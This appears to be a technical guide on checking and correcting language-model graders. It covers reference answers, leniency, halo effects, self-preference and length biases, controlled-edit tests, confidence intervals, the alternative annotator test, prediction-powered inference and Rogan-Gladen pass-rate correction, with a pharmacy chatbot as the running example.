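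Adding a good reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the grader the article. Two good summaries can select different facts, so the grader probably treated sentences that were true to the article as unsupported when the reference had no counterpart. The researchers predicted this result before they ran the experiment and found it again when they repeated it, but they tested only one grader and one collection of summaries. The result also fits the 2023 ChatGPT experiment on SummEval, where a human reference didn't help either.

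Medical advice falls between these two cases, because whether the patient should take a double dose has one right answer, but there are many good ways to explain it. A developer could therefore put the necessary facts in the rubric, which would make the grader less likely to treat every other difference as an error.

A grader may also ignore its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers for four sets of factual questions with wrong ones, and asked 13 models to grade by the reference they received. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The models should then have marked a response as correct if it gave the replacement name.

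On science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% with randomly chosen substitutes. The drop was larger when the substitute was famous and when the fact in question never changes, which suggests that the model relied on what it had learned in training. Stronger instructions reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking the model to reason first increased it to 66.2.

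In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points, which is more encouraging than their conclusion that the problem persists in more capable models. Reasoning models generally seem to follow the reference better. On the same science questions, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 49.3 points without reasoning and by 13.8 points in its reasoning version.

For most developers, a true reference that contradicts a grader's mistake is a more relevant case than an absurd reference. From one set of questions, Lee and colleagues took those that a grader had answered wrongly. They compared grading accuracy with the original reference and with a reference that gave the grader's own wrong answer. Accuracy was almost the same with both, so the graders followed the true reference about as well as one that agreed with them. This is consistent with the large gains that Krumdick and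 colleagues found.

A grader can be right to disregard the reference. In that experiment, one of the deliberately wrong references swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response.

### When knowing the answer isn't enough

Even a grader that has the correct answer can give the wrong mark. *RealMath-Eval* tested this with 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in real exams, on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Four models received a reference solution with marks for each step and reasoned through the student's work before scoring it.

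The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same mark as the human expert on only 37.9% of the solutions, and GPT-5.2 did so on 33.9%. Depending on the model, between 26% and 49% of the marks were wrong by at least two points. A second person who marked 50 of the solutions agreed exactly with the expert on 82% and never differed by as much as two points, so the marking scheme doesn't explain the models' errors.

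The researchers examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by two points or more. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, which a reference solution doesn't settle. The model often gave partial credit for the steps after a miscalculation, while the human marker followed the marking scheme and gave none. In 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in the other 18, it misjudged solutions that skipped steps or were presented unusually.

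The same models did better at grading solutions that other language models wrote for the same problems. Gemini's exact agreement with the expert was 67.6% on these solutions and 37.7% on the students' work. A developer who tests a grader only on model-written answers may therefore overestimate how well it would grade students' answers.

### Having the grader answer first

The simplest way to find the weak group is to have the grader answer the questions before it grades anyone else's answers:

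1. Give the grader each question in the comparison set, with the same settings it will use for grading. Ask several times, because it may get a question right by luck.
2. Have the experts mark these answers along with the others, without telling them which model wrote which.
3. Split the questions into those the grader answered correctly every time and the rest.
4. Calculate agreement separately for each group, and count how many wrong answers the grader accepted in each.

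Suppose a grader and a pharmacist each judge the same 200 chatbot answers. The grader could have answered 160 of the questions itself, and its verdicts match the pharmacist's on 152 of those (95%). On the other 40, they match on 22 (55%), about as well as a coin toss might have done. The overall agreement of 174 out of 200 (87%) sounds good enough to rely on, but it hides the weak agreement on those 40.

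The weak group has to be large enough to measure its agreement rate precisely. If a grader can answer 90% of the questions, a set of 200 answers leaves only about 20 in the weak group, and an agreement rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 answers in the weak group, the margin would be about 10 points. It is therefore worth having the grader answer a much larger pool of questions and adding more of the ones it gets wrong to the set, as long as the developer reports the two groups separately.

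As a second check, Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample of items again with references before relying on a grader without them. If many verdicts change, the grader lacked information that the references supplied. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a similar check that needs no new expert scores. Its graders rate answers already known to be right or wrong, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without. If a wrong answer scores 4 without the correct answer and 1 with it, the grader couldn't have caught the error alone.

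Nobody can know in advance which of the patients' questions the grader will be able to answer after launch, but sorting the test results by topic gives some guidance. If the grader correctly answers nearly every question about storing tablets but often gets drug interactions wrong, the developer can add the missing facts to the rubric for interactions or have a pharmacist grade answers on that topic.

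The test is less useful for summaries and other tasks that have no single right answer. Passing it also doesn't show that a grader marks well. Current models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so the graders in *RealMath-Eval* would probably have answered most of the exam questions correctly, but they gave most of the students the wrong mark.

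## Scores moved by things other than quality

A language model that can answer a question correctly may still misgrade a response because of features unrelated to quality, such as the response's length or which model wrote it. The scores alone rarely reveal this, because long answers that receive higher scores may also be better. To check, a developer can compare the grader's scores with experts' scores for the same responses, or change one feature of a response and see whether its score changes.

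### Leniency and bunching

In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored news summaries by 12 systems from 1 to 5. It was lenient on coherence, where its scores averaged 4.35 across all the systems and the human experts' averaged 3.35. For consistency with the article, it gave all 100 of one system's summaries a 5, close to the experts' average of 4.96. Because GPT-4's scores for that system didn't vary, their correlation with the experts' scores couldn't be calculated.

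The prompt can change how strict a grader is. In the same study, ChatGPT's average fluency score was 2.59 when it wrote a reason first and 3.66 when it chose from five described scores. The experts' average was 4.61, so ChatGPT was too harsh with both prompts.

Newer graders also err in both directions. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment industry experts. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of the five graders, all but GPT-5.4, were too lenient. Grok 4.3's scores were only 2 percentage points too high on average, but they were typically 13 points from the experts' scores, so most of its errors cancelled out.

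Language models tend to grade essays too harshly. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 11 of 12 models scored Portuguese essays below the human reference, by up to 189 points out of 1,000. On four sets of English essays, all 11 models were harsher than the two trained raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale, while the raters differed by only about 1%. Developers therefore can't assume that a grader is lenient, and have to measure how far and in which direction its average score differs from the human average on their task.

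A grader can also bunch its scores in a small part of the scale. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score story ideas from 1 to 7 on four qualities. For every quality, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a grader gave every system's lesson activities nearly full marks on several criteria. The rubric may be part of the cause, because expert teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, and only their written comments showed clear differences between the systems.

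Scores can also bunch towards the middle or bottom of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 25.4% of human ratings across six writing traits were a 4 or a 5, while none of the five language models gave those scores to more than 9.3% of the texts on any trait. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies how models avoid extreme scores on a clinical scale, where mistakes at the ends have the worst consequences for screening.

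Comparing the grader with the expert separately for weak and strong responses exaggerates this compression. In the Portuguese data, the models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some essays were in the top fifth only because the human score happened to be too high, so almost any second rater would have scored them lower. *LLM Judges as Raters* avoids this by sorting the English essays by one rater's scores and comparing the models with another rater. Compression then appeared in two of the four sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the last.

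### When one criterion affects another

Many rubrics ask for separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. If the pharmacist's rubric did this, the grader might lower a perfectly clear answer's clarity score because the answer left out a warning. When a general impression affects every separate score, psychologists call it a halo effect.

Graders' explanations sometimes show that they scored one criterion for reasons that belong to another. ChatGPT described one summary as well written and grammatically correct, then gave it 3 out of 5 for fluency because it left out details from the article. Shen and colleagues found reasons that belonged to another criterion in 42% of ChatGPT's consistency evaluations for one weak system and in 10% for a strong one. GPT-4 made similar mistakes, such as giving a summary 1 for fluency because it was a single sentence with too little information.

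Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, compared the text features that correlate with human and GPT scores for summaries. Human scores for relevance correlated with features of individual words, such as the number of difficult ones, while human scores for coherence correlated mainly with features of whole sentences. GPT models' scores for both qualities correlated about equally with the word features. These correlations don't prove that the models relied on those features, but they suggest that the models separate relevance from coherence less clearly than people do.

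A good essay is often good in several ways, so similar scores on different criteria don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. It subtracts this prediction from the actual score and correlates what is left across criteria. The average correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the 12 models.

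Trained human raters have the same problem. When models and two people scored the same English essays on the same traits, the correlations on one set of essays were 0.07 to 0.36 for the models and 0.36 and 0.47 for the people. On the other set, they were 0.27 to 0.58 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. This overturned the study's earlier comparison, in which the models looked worse but had scored different essays from the people.

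Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect in six cheap models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. This may help most with long rubrics, since the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* argues that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

A developer can test for the fault by adding spelling mistakes to the answer about the tablet without changing its advice. The writing score should fall, but the safety score should stay the same.

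### Does a grader favour its own text?

Developers often use the same model, or models from the same company, to write answers and to grade them. Suppose a grader gives its own model's answers an average of 4.5 and other models' answers 4.1. The 0.4 gap doesn't by itself show that the grader favors its own model, because that model's answers may be better. Comparing only those answers with human scores doesn't show it either. If pharmacists give them an average of 4.0, the grader scores them 0.5 points too high, but it may score other models' answers too high by the same amount.

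The two comparisons have to be combined:

| Average score | Grader's own answers | Other models' answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Pharmacists | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Grader minus pharmacists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) checks whether its grader favours itself. The grader was lenient, scoring texts written with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did and texts written with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it was too close to the usual cut-off to rule out a bias.

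Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, turned the same idea into a regression. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which produced 5,364 responses, and then scored all the responses on six qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Three trained people also scored every response. The regression is

grader's score = α + δ_j + β_j S + γ_j × own + λ × family + η_d + ε

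S is the average human score, δ_j is how high or low grader j tends to score in general, and β_j is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the response and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the bonus it adds to its own responses. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote the response, so λ is the bonus for those responses. The remaining terms are a constant (α), an adjustment for the quality that the grader is scoring (η_d) and random error (ε). In one simulated example, with a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, a response with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the grader did.

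The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses. Two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low, especially for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral graders didn't. The self-bias was about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, or roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, so even this small bias could change which of two leading models came first.

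Errors in the human scores can make real quality look like bias. Suppose the grader has no bias and its own answers really are 0.5 points better, but half the variation in human scores among comparable answers is random error. The regression would then estimate β as 0.5 instead of 1, so only 0.25 points of the gap would count as quality and the other 0.25 would count as self-bias. That much error is realistic, because the three raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, though all three gave the same score 81% of the time.

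The same problem would make a grader whose own answers are weak falsely appear biased against them. That fits some of the results, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the stronger models and Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar estimates when they replaced the human scores with scores from a model family they had left out of the comparison. I think some of the self-bias was real, but its exact size is uncertain.

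Newer studies also find that careful controls remove much of graders' apparent favouritism towards their own work. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The graders saw only these sets, so they could not recognise a model by its writing style. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. But most graders also gave Kimi's sets high scores. Once the researchers adjusted for each grader's strictness and the usual quality of each model's sets, and left out the two graders that bunched their scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

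The average can be near zero even if some graders favour their own work and others underrate theirs, and individual graders did vary considerably. There were also no human scores, so the adjustment relied on the graders' collective scores for each model's work.

An uncertain grader may pick its own wrong answer by mistake, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusts for how well a grader can judge the question. This reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76% on a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference remained significant for seven of 11 models. The study measures how often a grader prefers its own answer, so the result can't be converted into points on a scale.

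A detailed rubric doesn't remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it could noticeably distort scores on *HealthBench*, where the grader only checks specific criteria. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and weaker for easily checked ones, such as whether the response followed an instruction. Graders from the Llama family again showed no strong preference.

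### What a label can do

Telling a grader which model wrote a response has a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues paired sets that a grader had scored almost equally and labelled each one as the grader's own or another model's. They used both true and false labels, and the grader scored one set at a time.

The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. Who had really made the set didn't matter. Six of the ten graders raised the score for "own" and lowered it for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered it for "other".

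The researchers repeated the test with full research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Developers can avoid this effect by removing authors' names from the prompt. They should be especially careful when a model revises and rescores its own work.

### Length, style and confident tone

Early graders seemed to rate long answers higher, so developers changed some benchmarks. One common correction, described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), estimates how much length contributes to a model's share of wins and removes that part. Most of this evidence comes from comparisons between two responses, so it is weak evidence about single scores.

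The evidence is more reassuring for single scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that graders gave longer responses higher scores, but the link practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores. This shows that the graders didn't reward length any more than people did. The extra length wasn't necessarily useful, though, because the human raters may also have liked long answers for the wrong reasons.

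People seem to respond to surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple programs that compare two responses only by their surface form. These programs reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader could therefore agree with people fairly often just by favoring the same lengths and layouts.

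Recent studies disagree about how much length affects pairwise grading. Norman and colleagues measured a length effect below 0.011 for all 21 of their graders. But *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026, not the similarly titled study by Thakur and colleagues) found a strong effect in some models. It paired 50 responses with longer versions that elaborated without adding facts. On a measure where 0 means no preference for length, three graders scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while a Claude model scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter versions.

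A second set of pairs compared complete responses with shortened ones that had lost useful content. The three graders that favoured padding chose the complete response in 88% to 100% of these pairs, and Claude chose it in 96%. The graders could detect missing content, but some also rewarded words that added nothing. Norman and colleagues may have found so little bias because they used ordinary responses and one fixed measure of length, and they warn against assuming that the bias is gone.

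The best evidence on confident tone is still the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, in which changing the style of answers affected single scores much less than it affected comparisons between answers. But even a small effect could matter if a chatbot often sounds confident when it gives bad advice.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a controlled-edit test, the developer changes one feature of a response and scores both versions separately. Some edits should not change the score, such as adding blank lines or rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Other edits should lower it. For example, if the answer about the tablet is changed to tell the patient to take two tomorrow, its score should fall from 4 to 1.

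A developer needs to test a grader with both harmless and harmful edits. A grader that gives everything a 4 would pass every test with harmless edits, and one that scores at random would often change its score after a harmful edit. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that a grader's sensitivity to real changes can't be interpreted without knowing how stable its scores are under irrelevant ones, and they argue against combining the two measures into one number.

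RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* is a free tool that automates such tests. One model edits the responses, a second checks that the edits did what they were meant to do, and a person can accept, correct or reject them. In RAND's trial, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored school essays from 1 to 6 and gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench. The table shows how often their scores matched the expected score, averaged over the four graders.

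| Change to the response | Essays | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, scored again | 37.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Different layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 60.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer, same content | 42.5% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Shorter, same content | 47.5% | 72.5% | not reported |
| Changed to reverse the correct verdict | not tested | 50.0% | 63.3% |

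Only the HarmBench results clearly fit RAND's conclusion that changes in layout cause more trouble than changes in wording. On FORTRESS, layout changes did less harm than rewording. On essays, the graders matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unedited responses (first row), so the low figures for edited essays mostly show that the graders already disagreed with the expected scores.

The effect of length also varied by grader. GPT-4o's average error was smaller on lengthened essays than on unedited ones (0.6 points versus 0.9), while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was larger (1.3 versus 0.9). These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether longer essays got higher scores.

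The FORTRESS result in the last row of the table is more worrying. When RAND edited responses so that the correct verdict changed, the graders gave the right verdict on only half of them, and the worst grader was right on 30%. Faulty edits might explain some of this, though the reviewers accepted all the edits without changes.

RAND also edited 16 records of AI agents so that they broke a rule in the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 of the violations, and the other three graders caught 14 each. When RAND edited records to satisfy the rubric, Gemini accepted 12 of 16 and the others accepted 15 each. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records edited to break a rule, so a developer should read automatic edits of long transcripts before trusting them.

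Most of these tests used only ten responses, which is too few to detect a small bias. If repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.54, as in the earlier tablet example, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.54 = 0.76. The margin of error for the average difference is then about 0.47 points with ten pairs and about 0.15 with 100.

A developer can get a clearer answer than RAND did by comparing the grader's score for each edited response with its score for the original, and keeping the sign of the difference. Scoring the original twice shows how much its score varies by chance. The developer can also edit the prompt, for example by reversing the order of the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes that switching grader models doesn't remove biases that come from the prompt's structure.

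These tests need repeating after the chatbot changes, because scores become less trustworthy when developers optimise a system against the grader. Even if an edit raised few of the old version's scores, the new version may usually write in the style that edit produced.

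## Deciding whether to rely on the grader, and correcting its scores

A developer who knows a grader's faults still has to decide whether to use it. The main evidence is often one figure, such as a Spearman correlation of 0.60 on 50 items, and a different sample of 50 items would have given a different figure.

### How uncertain a correlation is

A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. To get one for a correlation, statisticians usually convert it to a scale on which random errors are roughly symmetrical:

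z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

A correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.693. For Spearman's correlation, the standard error of z is approximately

√((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)) = √(1.18 / 47) = 0.158

The interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.383 to 1.003. Converting these limits back gives correlations of 0.37 and 0.76. A grader with a correlation of 0.37 would be a poor judge of single answers, while one with 0.76 would be above the median of 0.69 in the healthcare review.

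More items narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Items | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many items. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the 50 items are five answers to each of ten questions, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because a grader that misunderstands a question may misgrade all five answers.

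*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing the lowest acceptable correlation, such as 0.7, before the test. An observed correlation of 0.70 is weak evidence that a grader meets that standard, because the true correlation could easily be lower. With 100 items, the observed correlation must be about 0.80 for the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.7.

Agreement rates are uncertain too. If the grader and a pharmacist give the same verdict on 45 of 50 answers, the 95% interval for their agreement is 79% to 96%. This interval was calculated with Wilson's method, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends for pass-or-fail results after simulating many small tests. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, recalculates a figure on many random resamples of the same items. Arawjo advises against using it for intervals with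 fewer than 100 items, because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow.

### Could the grader replace one of the experts?

Even a precise correlation doesn't show how much agreement is enough, because experts also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the grader with each expert in turn. At least three people score the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the researcher then follows these steps:

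1. Leave out one person, for example pharmacist A.
2. For each item, measure how far the grader's score is from the remaining pharmacists' scores, and how far A's score is from them.
3. Find the share of items on which the grader is at least as close as A, and the share on which A is at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because A's time costs far more than the grader's. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
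5. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than A's reduced share. If it is, the grader wins against A.
6. Repeat this for every pharmacist, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 answers, the grader is closer than A on 25, A is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the grader's share is 0.70 and A's is 0.75. With an allowance of 0.2, A's share drops to 0.55 and the grader's is significantly higher (p = 0.02, before the correction for several tests). With an allowance of 0.1, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.25). A grader can therefore pass even if it does slightly worse than the people it would replace.

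Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed without seeing any graded examples. With four graded examples in the prompt, some models also passed on the SummEval news summaries, where GPT-4o mini's average share of wins rose from 0 to 0.77. No model passed on MT-Bench, the tenth dataset.

An overall pass can hide failures on particular qualities. GPT-4o passed on a dataset about emotional support for queer youth, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities that experts rated. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each quality.

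The result also depends heavily on the allowance. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested allowance is largest for experts, which makes the test easiest to pass in fields where mistakes may do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to also consider how serious mistakes would be, so a developer who grades medical advice has good reason to choose an allowance below 0.2.

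A poor grader can do well on this test if nearly all the human scores are the same. Mistral 7B's scores for the news summaries had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones, yet they were at least as close as a person's more often, on average, than any other model's. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight. They also warn that a grader can pass because the people are bad at the task, so researchers should always report how well the people agreed with one another.

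Most importantly, a grader can score close to other people and still be wrong. If two pharmacists score an answer 4 and a third scores it 1 because it is dangerous, a grader that gives it a 4 ties with the first two and beats the third, so missing the danger improves its result. A developer who trusts one expert more than the rest can use a variant of the test, which measures whether the grader or less qualified people come closer to that expert.

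The original test requires the same people to score every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human scores for each, replaces one with the grader's score, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the grader may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.50 with only human scores, it must be above 0.45 by a statistically significant margin when the grader's scores are included.

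Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The figure of 95 is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best of five prompting methods after seeing the results. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They recommend the test only where the human raters' alpha, a measure of their agreement, is at least 0.2, because below that the raters agree too little with one another for the grader to match them.

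### Correcting an average score

A grader that passes such a test can still give a misleading average. A small set of expert scores can correct it.

Suppose a grader gives 2,000 of the chatbot's answers an average of 4.1. Pharmacists score another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same conversations, and the grader's scores for these are on average 0.8 points higher than theirs. The corrected average is 4.1 − 0.8 = 3.3. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method that combines a few human labels with many machine predictions. Its standard error is

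√(s_g²/N + s_d²/n)

Here s_g is the standard deviation of the grader's scores on the N graded answers, and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between the grader's and the pharmacist's scores on the n answers that both scored. If s_g is 0.9 and s_d is 0.7, the standard error is √(0.81/2,000 + 0.49/100) = 0.073, and the 95% interval is 3.16 to 3.44. Without the correction, the interval would be 4.06 to 4.14, which is narrow but far from the pharmacists' average.

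Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 expert scores. Grading 20,000 answers instead of 2,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.073 to 0.070.

The developer could also ignore the grader and average the pharmacists' 100 scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, their average has a standard error of 0.10. Without the grader, the developer would need about 190 expert scores to match the precision of the corrected average, about 90 more than with it.

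Many graders save less than that. A refined version of the method, PPI++, gives the grader's scores less weight when they predict the experts' scores badly, so that with enough labels the result is at least as precise as the expert scores alone. With this version, each expert score is worth about

1 / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

expert scores without a grader, where r is the correlation between the grader's and the experts' scores and N is the number of items the grader has scored. When N is very large, a correlation of 0.50 makes 100 expert scores worth 133, a correlation of 0.60 makes them worth 156, and one of 0.90 makes them worth 526. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4, which means a correlation of about 0.63, and would not use a grader with an r² below 0.2. GPT-4o's average correlation of 0.50 in JUDGE-BENCH lies between these limits.

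The experts must score a random sample. If the pharmacists score only answers that the grader flagged or that patients complained about, the average difference on those answers may be far from the average on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method also assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next, though newer versions relax this assumption. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 expert scores to calculate a correction.

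### High agreement doesn't make a comparison safe

Researchers often report that the grader agrees closely with people on a small sample, then run a significance test on its raw scores. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but the grader scores one of them 0.1 points higher because of its style. With 2,000 answers from each and a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, so this small bias produces a p-value below 0.001.

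In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, the risk of a false finding was greatest when several agreement measures, including quadratic weighted kappa, were about 0.80 to 0.90. It returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a less noisy grader makes a small bias easier to detect, and a statistical test can't tell that bias from a real difference. Arawjo also describes a case in which a real grader had "substantial agreement" with people, but the scores showed a clearly significant difference that didn't exist. This happened even though the design included several grader models and a separate validation set.

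Correcting each chatbot's average with its own expert scores removes this bias. Arawjo built corrected versions of nine common significance tests, and their false-positive rates stayed close to the intended 5% as long as the experts had scored a random sample.

### Correcting a pass rate

Pass rates need a different calculation when the developer knows how often the grader passes good and bad answers. Suppose it passes 70% of all answers, and pharmacists' checks show that it passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

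0.70 = 0.90θ + 0.40(1 − θ)

θ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It is well known in epidemiology, where tests for a disease also make both kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

A grader that passes too many bad answers can still underrate a good chatbot. If a grader passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and 95% of a chatbot's answers are good, it passes 0.90 × 95% + 0.40 × 5% = 87.5% of all the answers. This grader's pass rate overstates the share of good answers when that share is below 80% and understates it when the share is higher. A rise of 10 percentage points in good answers raises the pass rate by only 5.

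The corrected rate is often very uncertain. Its standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m_b + θ² × g(1 − g)/m_g) / (g − b)

where p is the grader's pass rate on N answers, g and b are the shares of good and bad answers that it passes, and m_g and m_b are the numbers of good and bad answers that the pharmacists checked. If they checked 120 good and 80 bad answers and the grader scored 2,000 others, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 49% to 71%.

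The pharmacists' 200 verdicts alone would have given a more precise estimate. The pharmacists judged 120 of the 200 answers good, which is also 60%, with a margin of error of 6.8 points instead of 11.5. PPI++ would reduce the margin to about 5.8 points, so it is the better choice here if the checked answers are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to measure.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when their correction beats human checking alone. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. None of the seven graders tested on their Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.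 Both tests used comparisons between two responses.

### When old expert scores no longer work

A correction based on expert scores for one version of a chatbot may not work for the next. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot so that 80% of its answers are good, and the grader still passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The grader then passes 80% of all answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 80%. Subtracting the old average excess of 10 points gives 70%, which is too low because the new version produces fewer bad answers for the grader to pass by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, despite its larger margin of error.

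The formula fails when the grader's error rates change. The new chatbot might make more convincing mistakes, as the system that could query a database did in the study of solar-cell questions. Suppose 60% of the new chatbot's answers are good, and the grader still passes 90% of the good ones but now passes 60% of the bad ones. The overall pass rate is then 78%. With the old error rates, the formula would estimate that (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 76% of the answers are good.

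Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, these were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
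| Rogan–Gladen, with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

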